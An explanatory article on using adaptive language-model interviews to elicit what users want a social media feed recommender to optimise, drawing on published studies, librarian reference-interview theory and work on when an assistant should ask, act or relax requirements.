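# Eliciting user preferences through adaptive interviews to specify what an AI recommender should optimise

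## What a recommender optimises and why users struggle to say what it should

A recommender selects and orders items for a user, such as posts on a social network, films on a streaming service or products in a shop. On a social network, the ordered list of posts is called the feed. Every recommender ranks items by an objective, or scoring rule, and social networks mostly build theirs from records of behaviour such as clicks, likes and viewing time. An elicitation interview is another way to build an objective. A system asks the user what the feed is for, choosing each question based on earlier answers. It then writes a specification, a statement of what the user wants, and builds the objective from it. Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this idea most directly in *Social Media Feed Elicitation*. They had a large language model interview people about a feed they would like, then ranked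 posts from the social network Bluesky using the results of those interviews.

### From candidates to an order

The "For You" feed on X, formerly Twitter, is unusually well documented because the company has published much of its code. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, followed a single post through the 2025 release. The system first gathers about 1,700 candidates, some from accounts the user follows and some from strangers. Filters drop duplicates, posts the user has already seen and anything older than 48 hours. For each survivor a model predicts the probability of 15 kinds of engagement, such as a like, a reply or a repost. The system then turns the predictions into one number, sorts by it, and slots in advertisements. The notes that X (2026) published with its May 2026 code give the central formula:

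Final score = Σ (weightᵢ × P(actionᵢ))

Likes and reposts carry positive weights. Predictions that the user will block or mute the author, or report the post, carry negative ones.

The probabilities are forecasts, which can be right or wrong. As Li and Gao (2026) point out in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, the weights are the platform's judgement of what each reaction is worth. In the 2023 version of X's algorithm, a reply had a weight of 13.5 and a like 0.5. Suppose one post has a 40% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply, and a second post has 10% and 3%. Counting only those two reactions, the first scores 0.335 and the second 0.455, so the second ranks higher. The weights that X published in August 2026 cut the reply to 5.0. If the like is kept at 0.5 for comparison, the scores become 0.25 and 0.20, and the first post ranks higher, although nothing about the user or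 the posts has changed. Some of the other weights are hard to guess from outside. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, reported that copying a post's link now counts forty times as much as liking it.

Other platforms differ more in the details than in the logic. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, YouTube optimised for clicks until 2012, which led to a flood of clickbait thumbnails, and then switched to expected watch time. A company may well want satisfied users who come back next year, but it has no good way to trace that outcome to the placement of a single post. It uses engagement as a proxy because it can see within seconds whether a user tapped.

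### What a finished video leaves out

Suppose someone watches a four-minute video about a new cancer treatment to the end. *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?* (Trattner, 2026) lists reasons a person might finish a video: they enjoy it, it frightens them, or they are checking whether it is true. The recommender logs the same completed view in each case. If it ranks by watch time, it will recommend more videos like this one, although only a viewer who enjoyed the video has given it much reason to. In Trattner's own example, a person reads about an illness for two weeks while a friend awaits test results. The results are reassuring, but the feed may keep showing content about the illness.

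More data helps with some of this. A tap on "not interested" is informative, and a platform can correct for people paying more attention to whatever is at the top of the page. But according to the Knight First Amendment Institute, users on most platforms engage with fewer than 1% of the posts recommended to them, and recording more completed views still doesn't show why people watched.

A revealed preference is what a person's behaviour suggests they want, and a stated preference is what they say they want. The two often disagree, and because people also act against their own wishes, neither can be assumed to show what they really want.

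### Who supplies the objective

If the platform infers the objective from behaviour, users only have to use the service. Jugovac and Jannach, in *Interacting with Recommenders*, count this low effort as the main attraction of the approach. But users often have no way to correct the system when its information about them is out of date or it has misread an action. The traditional remedy is to ask for ratings, though a substantial share of users will not rate anything. Rating takes effort now and improves recommendations only later, and many people do not realise that the two are connected.

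A user can also write a description of what they want to see. Until recently this was of little use, because no ranking system could act on a sentence like "calm local news, no crime", but language models now can. In October 2026 Meta announced Facebook controls that take requests in the user's own words, though Trattner notes that the company mixes those requests with its existing signals. A description takes a few minutes to type, and the user must think of everything that matters before seeing any posts.

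An interview moves part of that burden to the system, which comes up with the considerations while the user only reacts to them. The interview takes longer than typing a paragraph, so it is worth the time only if people leave out important things when they write alone.

### The articulation gap

Users do seem to struggle to say what a recommender should optimise. Popowski and colleagues use the term "articulation gap" for the difference between what users want from a feed and what they manage to write. One of their participants asked to learn about current events in "my community" without saying that this was north-east Ohio. Another asked for very funny videos with good jokes and, when shown two feeds, preferred the one with more political satire. Both descriptions are examples of underspecification, the omission of choices that matter to the user.

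Reminders did little to close the gap. Half of the 400 participants rewrote their description with a written prompt to consider the feed's purpose, its topics, how they wanted to feel and what to avoid. Many produced nearly the same text, and one recalled being afraid of "getting it wrong somehow". If people had simply forgotten things, a checklist would probably have helped. It might not have helped if they lacked motivation, which is possible because they were crowdworkers paid $11 for about 40 minutes. Popowski and colleagues leave open whether people lacked the ability or the will to write a better description.

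They suggest several deeper causes, drawn from psychology and design research. Their experiment compared feeds and did not measure any of these causes in the participants, so the case for each depends on how well an older finding applies here.

One possible reason users struggle to say what a recommender should optimise is the illusion of explanatory depth, in which people think they understand how something works until they have to explain it. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes the original procedure, by the psychologists Rozenblit and Keil. Participants rated their understanding of 48 items, such as zippers and can openers, on a 7-point scale. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation, and rated themselves again. Ratings fell once people had tried to explain. The effect was larger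 for causal mechanisms than for facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta, so it may apply less to taste in posts, which is not a mechanism. Popowski and colleagues apply the illusion to "mechanisms or preferences", adding preferences to the original claim.

*Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* traces part of people's overconfidence in their understanding of devices to mistaking knowledge of what a device does for knowledge of how its parts produce the result. Similarly, a person who writes "informative news" knows what the feed should do for them, and can easily feel that they also know which of ten thousand posts fit that description. That seems a fair account of the problem, but it is an analogy. A direct test would ask users to rate how completely they had described their feed, have them apply the description to actual posts, and then have them repeat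 the rating.

The planning fallacy applies less directly to describing a feed. *Knowledge of Previous Tasks* gives its original sense as the tendency to underestimate how long a task will take despite knowing that similar tasks overran. Kahneman and Tversky's explanation was that people attend to the particulars of the task in front of them (the inside view) and ignore the record of comparable cases (the outside view). Users describing a feed aren't estimating a duration, but they might make the same mistake by picturing an ideal post and disregarding what they know about the self-promotion and bare advertising links that fill real feeds.

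The explanation is disputed even in the research it comes from. *Self-regulation of time* finds no agreement among researchers on whether people tend to underestimate or overestimate how long tasks take. *Belief in optimism might be more problematic than actual optimism* argues instead that people predict badly because they misremember how long past tasks took, and notes that correcting the memory is one of the few interventions that works. If something similar held for feeds, showing users a sample of what they scrolled past last week would be better than asking them to imagine what could go wrong.

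Fixation is the claim that people settle on a familiar set of designs and cannot picture useful alternatives. The idea comes from research on designers, and describing a feed is a small design task. Popowski and colleagues cite evidence that people understand existing feeds mainly in terms of engagement, topics, and the platform's removal of keywords or toxic posts. They expect people to describe the feeds they want in similar terms, naming broad subjects and few exclusions, and saying little about tone or what makes a post worth reading. Another explanation is that users who ask for topics, after a decade of tools that offered topics, may be making a sensible guess about what the system can handle. Information scientists have long observed that people limit their requests to what they think is available. The study's instructions may also have encouraged broad descriptions, since they had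 participants choose from a list of feed types they had just written and ruled out very niche subjects and posts from particular people.

The last proposed cause is that users find it hard to foresee which posts they won't want. This idea draws more on observations of how people work than on laboratory effects. Designers adjust their plans in response to what they have just made, and the anthropologist Lucy Suchman argued that people seldom script their actions in advance and instead revise them as circumstances change. The idea applies almost directly to feeds, because the study contains examples of it. Participants said they were glad that the interview-based feed had spared them flag burning, self-promotion and a dog being sick. Few people would think to write "no sick dogs" in an empty text box, but most would know they didn't want the post as soon as they saw it. This cause has the best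 support of those proposed, and it doesn't depend on a theory of overconfidence.

### What happens to a quality nobody listed

An incomplete description can do harm if the ranking changes the qualities it leaves out. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives conditions under which such changes occur. In its model, a person cares about L attributes of the world, and their utility U rises with each. A machine receives an objective that depends on only J of them, with J smaller than L. The attributes draw on limited resources, so once these are fully used, more of one attribute means less of another.

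Their first theorem is that if the machine's optimisation settles, every unlisted attribute ends up at its lowest possible value. If an unlisted attribute were still above its minimum, the optimisation would not have settled, because the machine could lower that attribute slightly, use the freed resources on a listed one, and score higher.

Their worked example is a recommender with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, and their squares may add up to at most 100. The designers list only revenue and engagement quality, which are easier to measure. Suppose no attribute can go below zero, and the feed starts with the two listed attributes at 1 and the two unlisted ones at 7:

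| | Listed (each) | Unlisted (each) | Score the machine sees | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The optimisation increases true utility at first, but then reduces it to below its starting level. The machine's score rises throughout, so someone who watched only the score could not tell when to stop.

In the table, the loss stops at the floor. The main theorem concerns unlimited losses and requires two conditions. First, for any level of utility, the set of feasible states at least that good must be compact (closed and bounded). This means roughly that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. Diminishing returns on every attribute are enough for this, given some technical assumptions about how utility and resource use add up. Second, at least one unlisted attribute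 must be able to fall far enough. If both conditions hold, optimisation eventually pushes the person's utility below any given level, regardless of which attributes are listed or which algorithm is used.

A feed does not fully meet the second condition. It selects from existing posts, so the loss of diversity is limited to a page of near-identical posts. Competition between attributes is also an assumption, and real qualities sometimes increase together. X's score, for example, has no term for the credibility of a source. In a simulation calibrated on posts about the 2024 US election, Li and Gao tried 2,083 settings of the weights on predicted reactions, and 74.3% of them widened the credibility gap in exposure that they were trying to close. A different rule, which held a post back unless it was likely to draw replies and quotes, did better than any of those settings, even though it did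 not measure credibility either. It worked because posts from low-credibility sources drew a smaller share of replies. An omitted quality can therefore survive if it happens to go along with a listed one, but a user writing a description has no way of knowing which omitted qualities will do so.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two fixes. The machine could hold every unlisted attribute constant, so that a higher score means higher utility, but this requires it to protect attributes nobody has named. Or the person could keep updating the list. At each step they name the attributes that currently matter most to them, let the system make a small change, and then reassess. This guarantees improvement until the leading attributes matter equally, provided the system wastes no resources and makes changes slowly relative to how often the person can intervene. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*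 (2026) classifies the result under a related remedy, limiting how hard a system optimises.

The repairs do not include writing a complete list at the outset. Hadfield-Menell and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield argue in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) that a perfect specification is routinely impossible, for much the same reasons that commercial contracts leave things out. An interview that takes a user from two listed qualities to eight increases J, but J is still smaller than L. On this model, a good first interview is worth having, but the case for returning to the user once the feed has changed is stronger.

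## Three stages of questions: purpose, topics and qualities

Going from two listed qualities to eight helps only if the interviewer asks about the right ones. Popowski and colleagues used GPT-5, a language model from OpenAI, as the interviewer and published its prompts. The interview starts from a description the user has already typed. Its three main stages cover the purpose of the feed, its topics, and the qualities that make a post worth reading. For each stage, the designers wrote a short list of goals, which are things the interviewer has to find out. The model receives that list when the stage begins, along with interviewing rules that stay the same throughout.

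The model writes the questions itself, so someone who wants recipes and someone who wants medical research get different questions that serve the same goals. After each answer, the user rates how important that preference is, and the system checks whether it has enough information to move on.

This example follows one interview from start to finish, with an invented user and invented questions. The user types only "posts about science". Her tastes resemble the illustrations that Popowski and colleagues give of what each stage might uncover.

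### Purpose

The first stage is meant to establish three things. The first is the user's intention: whether they come to the feed for information, inspiration, entertainment or something else, and how focused the feed must be to provide that. The second is the user's situation, if the choice of posts depends on it. The third is how the user wants to feel, or not feel, while reading.

In an interview about medical research, the user was asked to imagine a single post and answer the question, "what's the main job you want it to do for you?" The model's suggested answers were alerting the user to new studies, summarising key takeaways, offering critical commentary and sharing practical clinical tips. All four are kinds of post about medical research, so no list of topics could separate them. Without an answer, the ranking would depend on a guess about which kind the user wanted.

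A user's situation can simply be their location. The interviewer asked the participant who had written "my community" which city or region they meant, and the resulting specification named the area.

The interviewer asks the invented reader whether she would like a post to keep her up to date, teach her something useful, or help her unwind. She says she reads in bed after work and wants to unwind. When asked how she would like to feel, she says calm and slightly amazed. Her original request for "posts about science" would have allowed warnings about antibiotic resistance and arguments over research funding.

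### Topics

The second stage sets the boundaries of the subject. The interviewer asks which related topics to include and which subtopics to prioritise, or whether the user would prefer breadth and some surprises. It also asks which topics that often come up alongside the subject would distract or upset the user. A description can leave out topics the user would enjoy or include topics they would not.

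One participant asked for live scores, injury reports, trade rumours and analysis without naming a sport. The interviewer asked which sports or leagues to cover, adding that "any major sports" was a fine answer. The participant named American football, basketball, baseball and mixed martial arts. The feed built from the original description was mostly about soccer, and the participant did not like it at all. In an interview about food, the interviewer instead suggested topics to add: kitchen gadgets, grocery deals, cooking failures and food history. Someone asking for recipes is unlikely to list these unprompted.

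For the invented reader, the interviewer can now build its suggestions around winding down. It asks whether she would like some subjects to come first, such as space, animals or the physics of everyday things. She picks astronomy but is happy to see other science too. It then asks whether any science topics would spoil her evening. She names human biology, because surgery and disease make her squeamish.

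### Qualities

In the third stage, the interviewer asks what separates a good post from a bad one on the same topic. The first goal is to learn which qualities to favour, such as tone, framing or depth. The prompt instructs the model to focus on those likely to matter for the feed, which might be fact versus opinion for news or the level of vocabulary for science. The second goal is to learn which qualities would distract, distress or displease the user.

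The best case for this stage comes from a participant who described their preferences only by naming two teams, the Buffalo Bills and the Seattle Mariners. The names were very precise as topics. The interviewer asked whether quick updates should be neutral and factual or could include some fan excitement. The participant answered "factual" and marked the preference as essential, so the specification ruled out posts that were only opinion, hype or banter. The participant said the feed built from the team names alone contained "a lot of opinions".

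Questions about what to exclude usually include suggestions. In the medical interview, the model suggested excluding sensational words such as "breakthrough" and "cure", cherry-picked anecdotes, clickbait phrasing and political rants about health policy.

The interviewer asks the invented reader whether she would rather read fun facts or news of the latest papers. She chooses fun facts and doesn't mind if they are decades old. She wants plain language. She has no preference about jokes, and the interviewer doesn't ask about them further. Astronomers post a lot about new papers, so without this stage her feed could have been full of abstracts about exoplanet atmospheres.

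A short fourth stage lets the user add or correct anything the interviewer did not get to. The user has mostly been answering questions until then, and an early misunderstanding may have gone unnoticed. The invented reader uses this stage to say that animals are welcome. She had objected only to human biology, and a system that thought she objected to all biology would have kept octopuses out of her feed. The system then writes the specification, which the user can correct again.

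### Rules for the interviewer

The model has seven rules. Popowski and colleagues explain only some of them, so the right-hand column below is based partly on how the system works and partly on the problems their earlier participants had.

| Rule | Failure it guards against |
|---|---|
| Ask one question at a time | The user answers half of a double question, or gives one importance rating to two preferences |
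| Ask questions that take a sentence or two to answer | The user is back to composing an essay in an empty box |
| Stick to the text of a single post | The user asks for pictures, particular authors or a balance of post types, which the ranking cannot handle |
| Suggest only options common on Twitter or Bluesky | The user chooses a kind of post that hardly anyone writes |
| Offer ways to broaden a request that has become too specific | Almost nothing qualifies for the feed |
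| Make clear that "no preference" is fine, and don't ask similar questions afterwards | The user makes up a preference to be helpful, and the ranking enforces it |
| Aim for two or three questions a stage, and fewer than four | The user gets tired, and the questions get pickier |

The rules about available options, broadening and "no preference" are based on a pilot study with 102 participants. The pilot's prompt already told the model not to force people to narrow their topic, but the interviews still tended towards more specific feeds. One participant had asked for positive posts that would help them grow and discover new places. Their interview produced 170 words about their interest in the inner workings of high-fashion ateliers, and they preferred the feed made from their own description because it had more positive posts. Many of the participants who preferred the interview's feed had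 been good at telling the model when they did not care about a question. The current rules try to give everyone that option, so that users don't have to be assertive to use it.

The interviewer model does not always follow the rules in its prompt. It should not ask about the balance between types of post, because the system scores posts one by one and cannot control that balance. Yet one of the published questions about the purpose of a food feed offers practical tips, entertainment or "a balanced mix", and the system could not deliver the third option.

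Other researchers have settled on similar rules. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) includes a prompt for an assistant that asks people how they like information presented. The prompt also limits the assistant to one concise question per turn and has it leave out of the final profile anything the user had no strong preference about. To make answering easy, the assistant offers numbered levels, such as 1 for a brief overview and 5 for a very detailed one. Numbered levels suit questions about detail, but they would suit questions about a feed's purpose much less well, because purposes such as relaxing and keeping up with the news don't fall on a single scale.

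### The librarian's version

Popowski and colleagues compare their method to the reference interview, the conversation in which a librarian works out what a library user needs. Brown (2008), in *The Reference Interview*, gives the example of a student who asks for the latest issue of *Time* magazine. The librarian could point to the shelf, but the student may be writing a paper on the war in Iraq and have picked *Time* because it seemed like a magazine that covers wars. A search for articles on the war would then serve them far better. Or the student may half-remember articles about exercise that ran in *Newsweek* three months ago. In the professional guidelines that Brown teaches from, searching is only the fourth of five steps, after being approachable, showing interest, and listening and inquiring.

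Brown also shows why a librarian asks about the person as well as the subject. A request for information on breast cancer might come from a biology graduate student, a teenager with a school paper, a government official who wants statistics, or a woman who has just been diagnosed. Each needs different material and a different amount of tact, even though they all use the same words.

The theory behind this practice is older. The information scientist Robert Taylor recorded interviews of 60 to 90 minutes with librarians at specialist libraries, whose clients tended to have substantial questions and firm views about the answers. Taylor, in *Question-Negotiation and Information Seeking in Libraries* (1968), distinguished four levels through which a need for information passes:

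1. The visceral need is the actual need before it has been put into words, perhaps only a vague dissatisfaction.
2. The conscious need is a description in the person's head, probably ambiguous and rambling.
3. The formalised need is a clear statement of the question.
4. The compromised need is the question as the person puts it to the library, recast to fit what they think the library can deliver.

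For the invented reader, this might begin as a feeling that the feed on her phone is making her tense. She then thinks vaguely about how she used to enjoy programmes about planets. She might eventually decide that she wants gentle, surprising facts about the universe, but she types "posts about science" because feed tools take topics as input.

In Taylor's account, the librarian starts from the compromised question and works back with the inquirer to the formalised need, and sometimes to the conscious one, before turning the result into a search. The need can differ considerably from the question. One inquirer asked for a copy of *Aviation Week* but was working on a company's proposal for commercial aviation. Another wanted to check whether a certain place existed, and the conversation ended in a search for information on rat repellents. One librarian thought that having inquirers write their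 question down "doesn't help one bit", because writing gives no feedback. Asking someone to describe a feed in an empty text box has the same problem.

Taylor also listed five kinds of information that librarians try to obtain, roughly in this order: the subject, the reason for asking, the inquirer's background, how the request relates to the way the library organises its material, and what sort of answer the inquirer will accept. In the feed interview, the subject corresponds to topics, the reason and background to purpose, and the acceptable answer to qualities. The request's relation to the library's material has the weakest counterpart, because a librarian knows the collection, whereas the feed interviewer has only a language model's general knowledge of what people post and does not look at the posts it will later rank.

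Taylor's work is limited as evidence because it reports what librarians said about their own practice, and Taylor noted that no quantitative data on the process existed. The comparison with feeds is also loose. A student with a paper to write will find out whether the librarian's articles were useful. Popowski and colleagues point out that someone who wants entertainment may have no comparable need to check the result against, and is more likely to move away from their first intention as the interview goes on. The invented reader presumably had some wish before she typed anything, but the octopuses may have occurred to her only when the interviewer mentioned animals.

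### Why purpose comes first

Taylor's librarians usually established the subject before the motive. The feed interview asks about purpose before topics, but by then the user has already typed a description, which is usually a list of topics. Asking about topics again would invite a longer list. A question about purpose is hard to answer with another topic, so it makes the user think about what the feed should do for them.

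Knowing the user's purpose also improves the questions that follow. In the pilot study, one topic question began "When you're winding down" and suggested topics including nature, space, everyday science and titbits of history. The participant replied with film, do-it-yourself electronics, data networks, space and geology, and later said the feed had more content they could learn from. If the same person had wanted to keep up with their profession, most of those suggestions would have been useless. An interviewer that began with topics would have had little basis for choosing which examples to suggest.

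People may also find questions about purpose easier to answer. Taylor observed that inquirers who cannot define what they want can often explain why they need it, and called the reason for asking probably the most critical thing a librarian learns. *Neutral questioning* (Dervin and Dewdney, 1986) recommends that librarians ask about the situation behind a request, the gap the person faces and the use they expect to make of the answer. *Are We Getting Warmer?* (Radford and Connaway, 2007), a study of librarians working by online chat, includes the sample question "How are you hoping to use this information?" *Soliciting User Preferences in Conversational Recommender Systems via Usage-related Questions* (Kostric, Balog and Radlinski, 2021) starts from a similar observation about shoppers, that those new to a type of product struggle with questions about its features but can easily say what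 they plan to do with it. The paper presents a system that finds sentences about use in product reviews and turns them into questions. For a bicycle, that would mean asking whether the shopper plans to commute on it before asking about gears.

The argument carries over best to users who don't know what kinds of post are available. A fan who wants scores for two teams already knows the subject and the reason, so a question about purpose may seem like a delay.

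Another drawback of starting with purpose is that an early answer influences everything after it. The invented reader said she wanted to unwind because she was thinking about weeknights. On a Saturday morning she might enjoy an argument about dark matter, but an interviewer that has recorded relaxation as her purpose is unlikely to suggest one. Popowski and colleagues tested the interview as a whole against descriptions that people wrote themselves. They did not test other orders of the stages, so the case for putting purpose first rests on reasoning and on what librarians do.

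### From broad to specific

Within a subject, other systems also move from general questions to detailed ones. Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues (2025), in *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models*, trained a model to do this for films. They started with profiles of people's tastes, which a language model had written from their ratings. A second model sorted the contents of each profile from general to specific and wrote a question that each piece would answer. The researchers then deleted the pieces one at a time, starting with the most specific, until the profile was empty. They paired each incomplete profile with the question that would restore the next missing piece. Training on these pairs taught a smaller model, Gemma 7B, to ask the next question based on what the profile already contains.

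To check the order, they calculated an average position for each subject of conversation:

WR = Σ i × p(i)

Here i is a position in the conversation and p(i) is the probability that the subject comes up at that position. A subject that comes up first in half the conversations and third in the other half scores 2. Genre, film era and decade had the lowest scores, so the model tended to ask about them first. Directors, visual style and tone came later, and special effects, humour and atmosphere came last. This order resembles the feed interview's step from topics to qualities, but the film model has no purpose stage. It would ask someone whether they like comedies without asking whether they are choosing a film for a first date or a long flight.

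The trained model asked up to ten questions of a simulated user, a second language model that answered from a complete profile. The researchers then compared the profile the trained model had pieced together with the original. Training raised the score from 0.40 to 0.68 on ROUGE, which measures how much the wording of two texts overlaps. The gain shows that the model learned to ask questions that the profiles could answer. It is little evidence on whether broad questions should come first, because the trained model was compared with an untrained one, not with one trained to ask in a different order. A simulated user is also a poor test of order because it has the full profile and can answer a question about atmosphere as readily at the start as at the end. A person may need the earlier questions to work out what they think.

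Xia, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When and How to Ask*, showed 328 participants prewritten film conversations and had them choose what the system should say next. The eight scenarios ranged from a user with only a vague idea to one with specific wishes. In the vague ones, participants mostly chose questions about attributes, such as genre. As the user's wishes became more definite, participants increasingly chose questions that offered actual films to pick between, and by the later scenarios these were the more popular choice. Only 21% thought attribute questions would be enough in every situation, and 25% thought the same of questions about particular films.

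The participants judged conversations on behalf of an imaginary user, so the study measures which questions look sensible, not which produce better recommendations. Still, it suggests a change to the later part of the feed interview. Popowski and colleagues' interviewer describes kinds of post throughout, and users see no actual posts until the system has built the feed. Once the invented reader has chosen astronomy and fun facts, showing her two real posts about Saturn and asking which she would rather read might reveal more than another question about tone.

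## Following up an answer and deciding when to stop

After each answer, an interviewer has to choose between a follow-up, a new question and the next stage. The answer may be too vague to use, or clear but about something the user hardly cares about. Popowski and colleagues divide this work between two prompts. The language model uses one to write the questions and the other to read the conversation and decide whether the stage is finished.

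### The loop inside a stage

Each turn of the interview has four steps:

1. The interviewer asks one question.
2. The user answers in their own words.
3. The user rates how important it is for the feed to follow the preference they have just expressed: mildly preferred, preferred or essential.
4. A language model checks whether the conversation so far meets the stage's goals, and replies only YES or NO.

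After a YES the next stage begins, and after a NO the interviewer asks another question.

The importance rating records how much a preference matters to the participant, which the wording of an answer often leaves out. These ratings are rough. The participant from north-east Ohio, for instance, rated the location only as preferred, then named the local focus as something they liked about the finished feed. But ratings give the system some basis for deciding which preferences may exclude a post and which should only move it up or down.

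The prompt for the sufficiency check gives four grounds for moving on:

- The user's answers are clear, complete and specific enough to meet the goals.
- The user has shown that they want to proceed.
- The user has repeatedly had no preference.
- The questions have become repetitive or too specific.

The model has to treat a question as unanswered if the answer is incomplete, vague or needs further definition. However, it may combine several replies into one answer, and it should not insist on an answer that the user has explicitly declined to give. The other three grounds allow the interview to continue even if it has not met its goals.

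The check gives no reason for a NO, so the interviewer has to work out from the conversation whether the last answer was unclear or one of the goals has not yet been raised. The target of two or three questions per stage is in the interviewer's rules but not in the check, even though the interviewer doesn't decide when a stage ends.

### One useful follow-up and one too many

Suppose the invented science reader has reached the third stage, which covers the qualities of posts. The interviewer asks what would put her off a science post at bedtime. She types "nothing too heavy" and rates it essential.

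"Heavy" could mean sad or difficult. A post about Laika, the dog that died in orbit, is sad but easy to follow. A post about measuring the distance to the Moon with lasers might be cheerful but impossible to follow when she is half asleep. The check should return NO, because the word needs further definition. The interviewer asks which she means, and she says difficult. An interviewer that guessed would probably have wrongly chosen sad, because she had said earlier that she wanted to feel calm. Her answer adds a usable requirement to the specification, which is plain language.

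The check should now return YES. Suppose it returns NO, and the interviewer asks whether posts should explain sizes and distances with comparisons or with figures. She has never thought about this and enjoys both. She types "comparisons, I guess" because the question offered it, and rates it as a mild preference. The ranking may now mark down a post saying that the light we see from the Andromeda galaxy left it 2.5 million years ago, even though she came for calm and slightly amazing facts like that.

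The question about "heavy" kept the interviewer from misreading a preference she already had, but the question about comparisons gave her a new one. An interviewer that tries too hard to avoid misreading preferences will more often create them.

### Why there is always another question

A model with knowledge of what people post can ask a narrower follow-up question about any answer. One published question is "How sharp should the snark be", with options from light and playful to "full-on spicy takes". Whatever the user chose, the interviewer could then ask about swearing, puns or acceptable targets. A goal such as finding out which qualities matter gives the interview no natural end, because no list of qualities is complete, and a model that tried to complete one would keep asking questions indefinitely.

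Something like this happened in the pilot study, where the interviews drifted towards increasingly specific feeds. At that time, users could pass the check only by answering every question in the goal clearly and completely or by showing that they wanted to proceed. After the pilot, Popowski and colleagues added the importance rating and the exits for when users repeatedly had no preference or the questions became repetitive or too specific.

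They also rewrote some of the goals. In the pilot, the goal of the topic stage was to find out whether the user wanted to focus on niche subtopics. It is now to find out which subtopics to prioritise, "if any", or whether the user would prefer breadth, so someone who wants variety can meet the goal by saying so. They made all these changes at once, so the results cannot show how much each one helped. Some participants in the main study still found their feeds too narrow. Part of the difficulty is that a language model of the same kind that wrote the question has to judge whether it is too specific.

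Users don't reliably stop the interview either. Popowski and colleagues saw participants answer questions they didn't feel strongly about, which can lead a system to rely on weak signals. Typing a short answer is easier than telling an interviewer that its question is irrelevant, and a paid participant may assume that every question has a purpose. The researchers suggest telling users more plainly that they can push back.

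### "No preference" and "not sure"

"No preference" is useful information. When the invented reader says it about jokes, the ranking should neither favour nor penalise them. If she says it several times in a stage, the remaining questions are probably also about things that don't matter to her, though she might instead be tired or not have understood the questions. In any of these cases, asking more of the same is unlikely to help.

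A user who gives a tentative answer such as "comparisons, I guess" may have a weak preference or may be making one up on the spot. Popowski and colleagues recommend letting people mark a preference as tentative, low-priority or "not sure", and having the system treat those answers differently when it ranks. The lowest level on their own scale is "mildly preferred", so users who don't know what they prefer still have to indicate a preference.

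How much a preference matters to someone can also differ from how sure she is of it. The invented reader might be quite certain that she slightly dislikes emojis, but unsure whether she minds news about melting glaciers at bedtime, even though it would ruin her evening if she does. The scale can record her view of emojis as "mildly preferred", but it has no level that fits her view of the glacier news. When she is unsure in this way, the system could show her a couple of posts, or leave the matter out of the specification and ask again after she has used the feed for a week.

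### Asking only when the answer matters

The feed interview's check is about whether the user has said enough. One could instead check whether anything the user might still say would change the result. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, turned this idea into exact rules for an assistant that has incomplete information:

- **Act** if at least one action is acceptable whatever the missing information turns out to be.
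- **Ask** if every possibility has an acceptable action but no single action is acceptable under all of them.
- **Relax** if no action meets the requirements. The assistant should then propose the cheapest change to the requirements that would allow one.

When the missing information is a preference, the test for acting is whether the following set contains anything:

R = ⋂ Γ(p), taken over every p consistent with what people have said

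Here p is one possible complete set of the user's preferences, and Γ(p) is the set of actions that would be acceptable if the user had those preferences. R contains the actions that are acceptable for every such p.

In a worked example, four residents each rank four flats. They have agreed to take the flat whose lowest ranking from any resident is highest, so that nobody is too unhappy.

| Resident | 1st choice | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
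|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Flat 4 | Flat 3 | Flat 1 | Flat 2 |
| 2 | Flat 4 | Flat 2 | Flat 1 | Flat 3 |
| 3 | Flat 1 | Flat 3 | Flat 2 | Flat 4 |
| 4 | Flat 2 | Flat 4 | Flat 1 | Flat 3 |

Flat 1 never comes lower than third, and every other flat comes last for somebody, so flat 1 wins. If the assistant doesn't know whether resident 1 prefers flat 3 or flat 1, it has no reason to ask, because flat 1 wins either way. But if it doesn't know whether resident 1 prefers flat 1 or flat 2, it does have to ask. If resident 1 prefers flat 2, flat 1 drops to last place on their list and flat 2 becomes the only flat that nobody puts last, so flat 2 wins.

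If the residents also insist on a rent of at most 7,000 and a commute of at most 18 minutes, no flat qualifies, and asking more questions about taste cannot change that. The assistant should instead propose raising the rent limit to 10,000, which would make flat 3 qualify, or the commute limit to 52 minutes, which would make flat 4 qualify.

Li and colleagues wrote 4,320 puzzles of this sort about choosing flats, scheduling meetings, allocating objects and matching two groups. An exact solver determined the correct decisions. In half of the puzzles, the right decision was to act at once. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made the right decision in 92.6% of all the puzzles. Of its 321 errors, 303 were in puzzles where it could have acted at once. It got 14% of those puzzles wrong, compared with fewer than 1% of the puzzles that required asking a question or relaxing a requirement. Similarly, 468 of the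 551 errors made by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 were in puzzles where it could have acted at once.

No real users took part. The preferences were formal rankings, and the tests of what models did after asking used replies fixed in advance. The puzzles show that a model can be very good at noticing missing information but poor at recognising when it doesn't need that information.

On a subset of 2,160 puzzles, GPT-6 Astra's accuracy rose from 92.6% to 94.6% when the prompt spelled out what each kind of response had to contain, and to 97.6% when the model also had to supply evidence, such as the best action under each possible preference. The feed interview's check, by contrast, forbids any explanation. The interview might stop at better moments if the model first had to describe the posts that each possible answer would add or remove, though nobody has tested this on feeds.

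Requiring the system to ask whenever an answer could change what it does is too strict for a feed. Almost any answer would change something in a set of twenty posts, so the system would nearly always have to ask. It should ask only when the change would be large enough to justify another question, which requires putting a value on the answer.

The rule for relaxing requirements applies more directly. If Bluesky has hardly any posts that meet all the invented reader's requirements, another question about tone can only worsen the shortage. She should hear that few posts qualify and choose which requirements to relax. The feed interviewer cannot see the available posts, so it has to guess when to suggest this.

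### Training a model to ask

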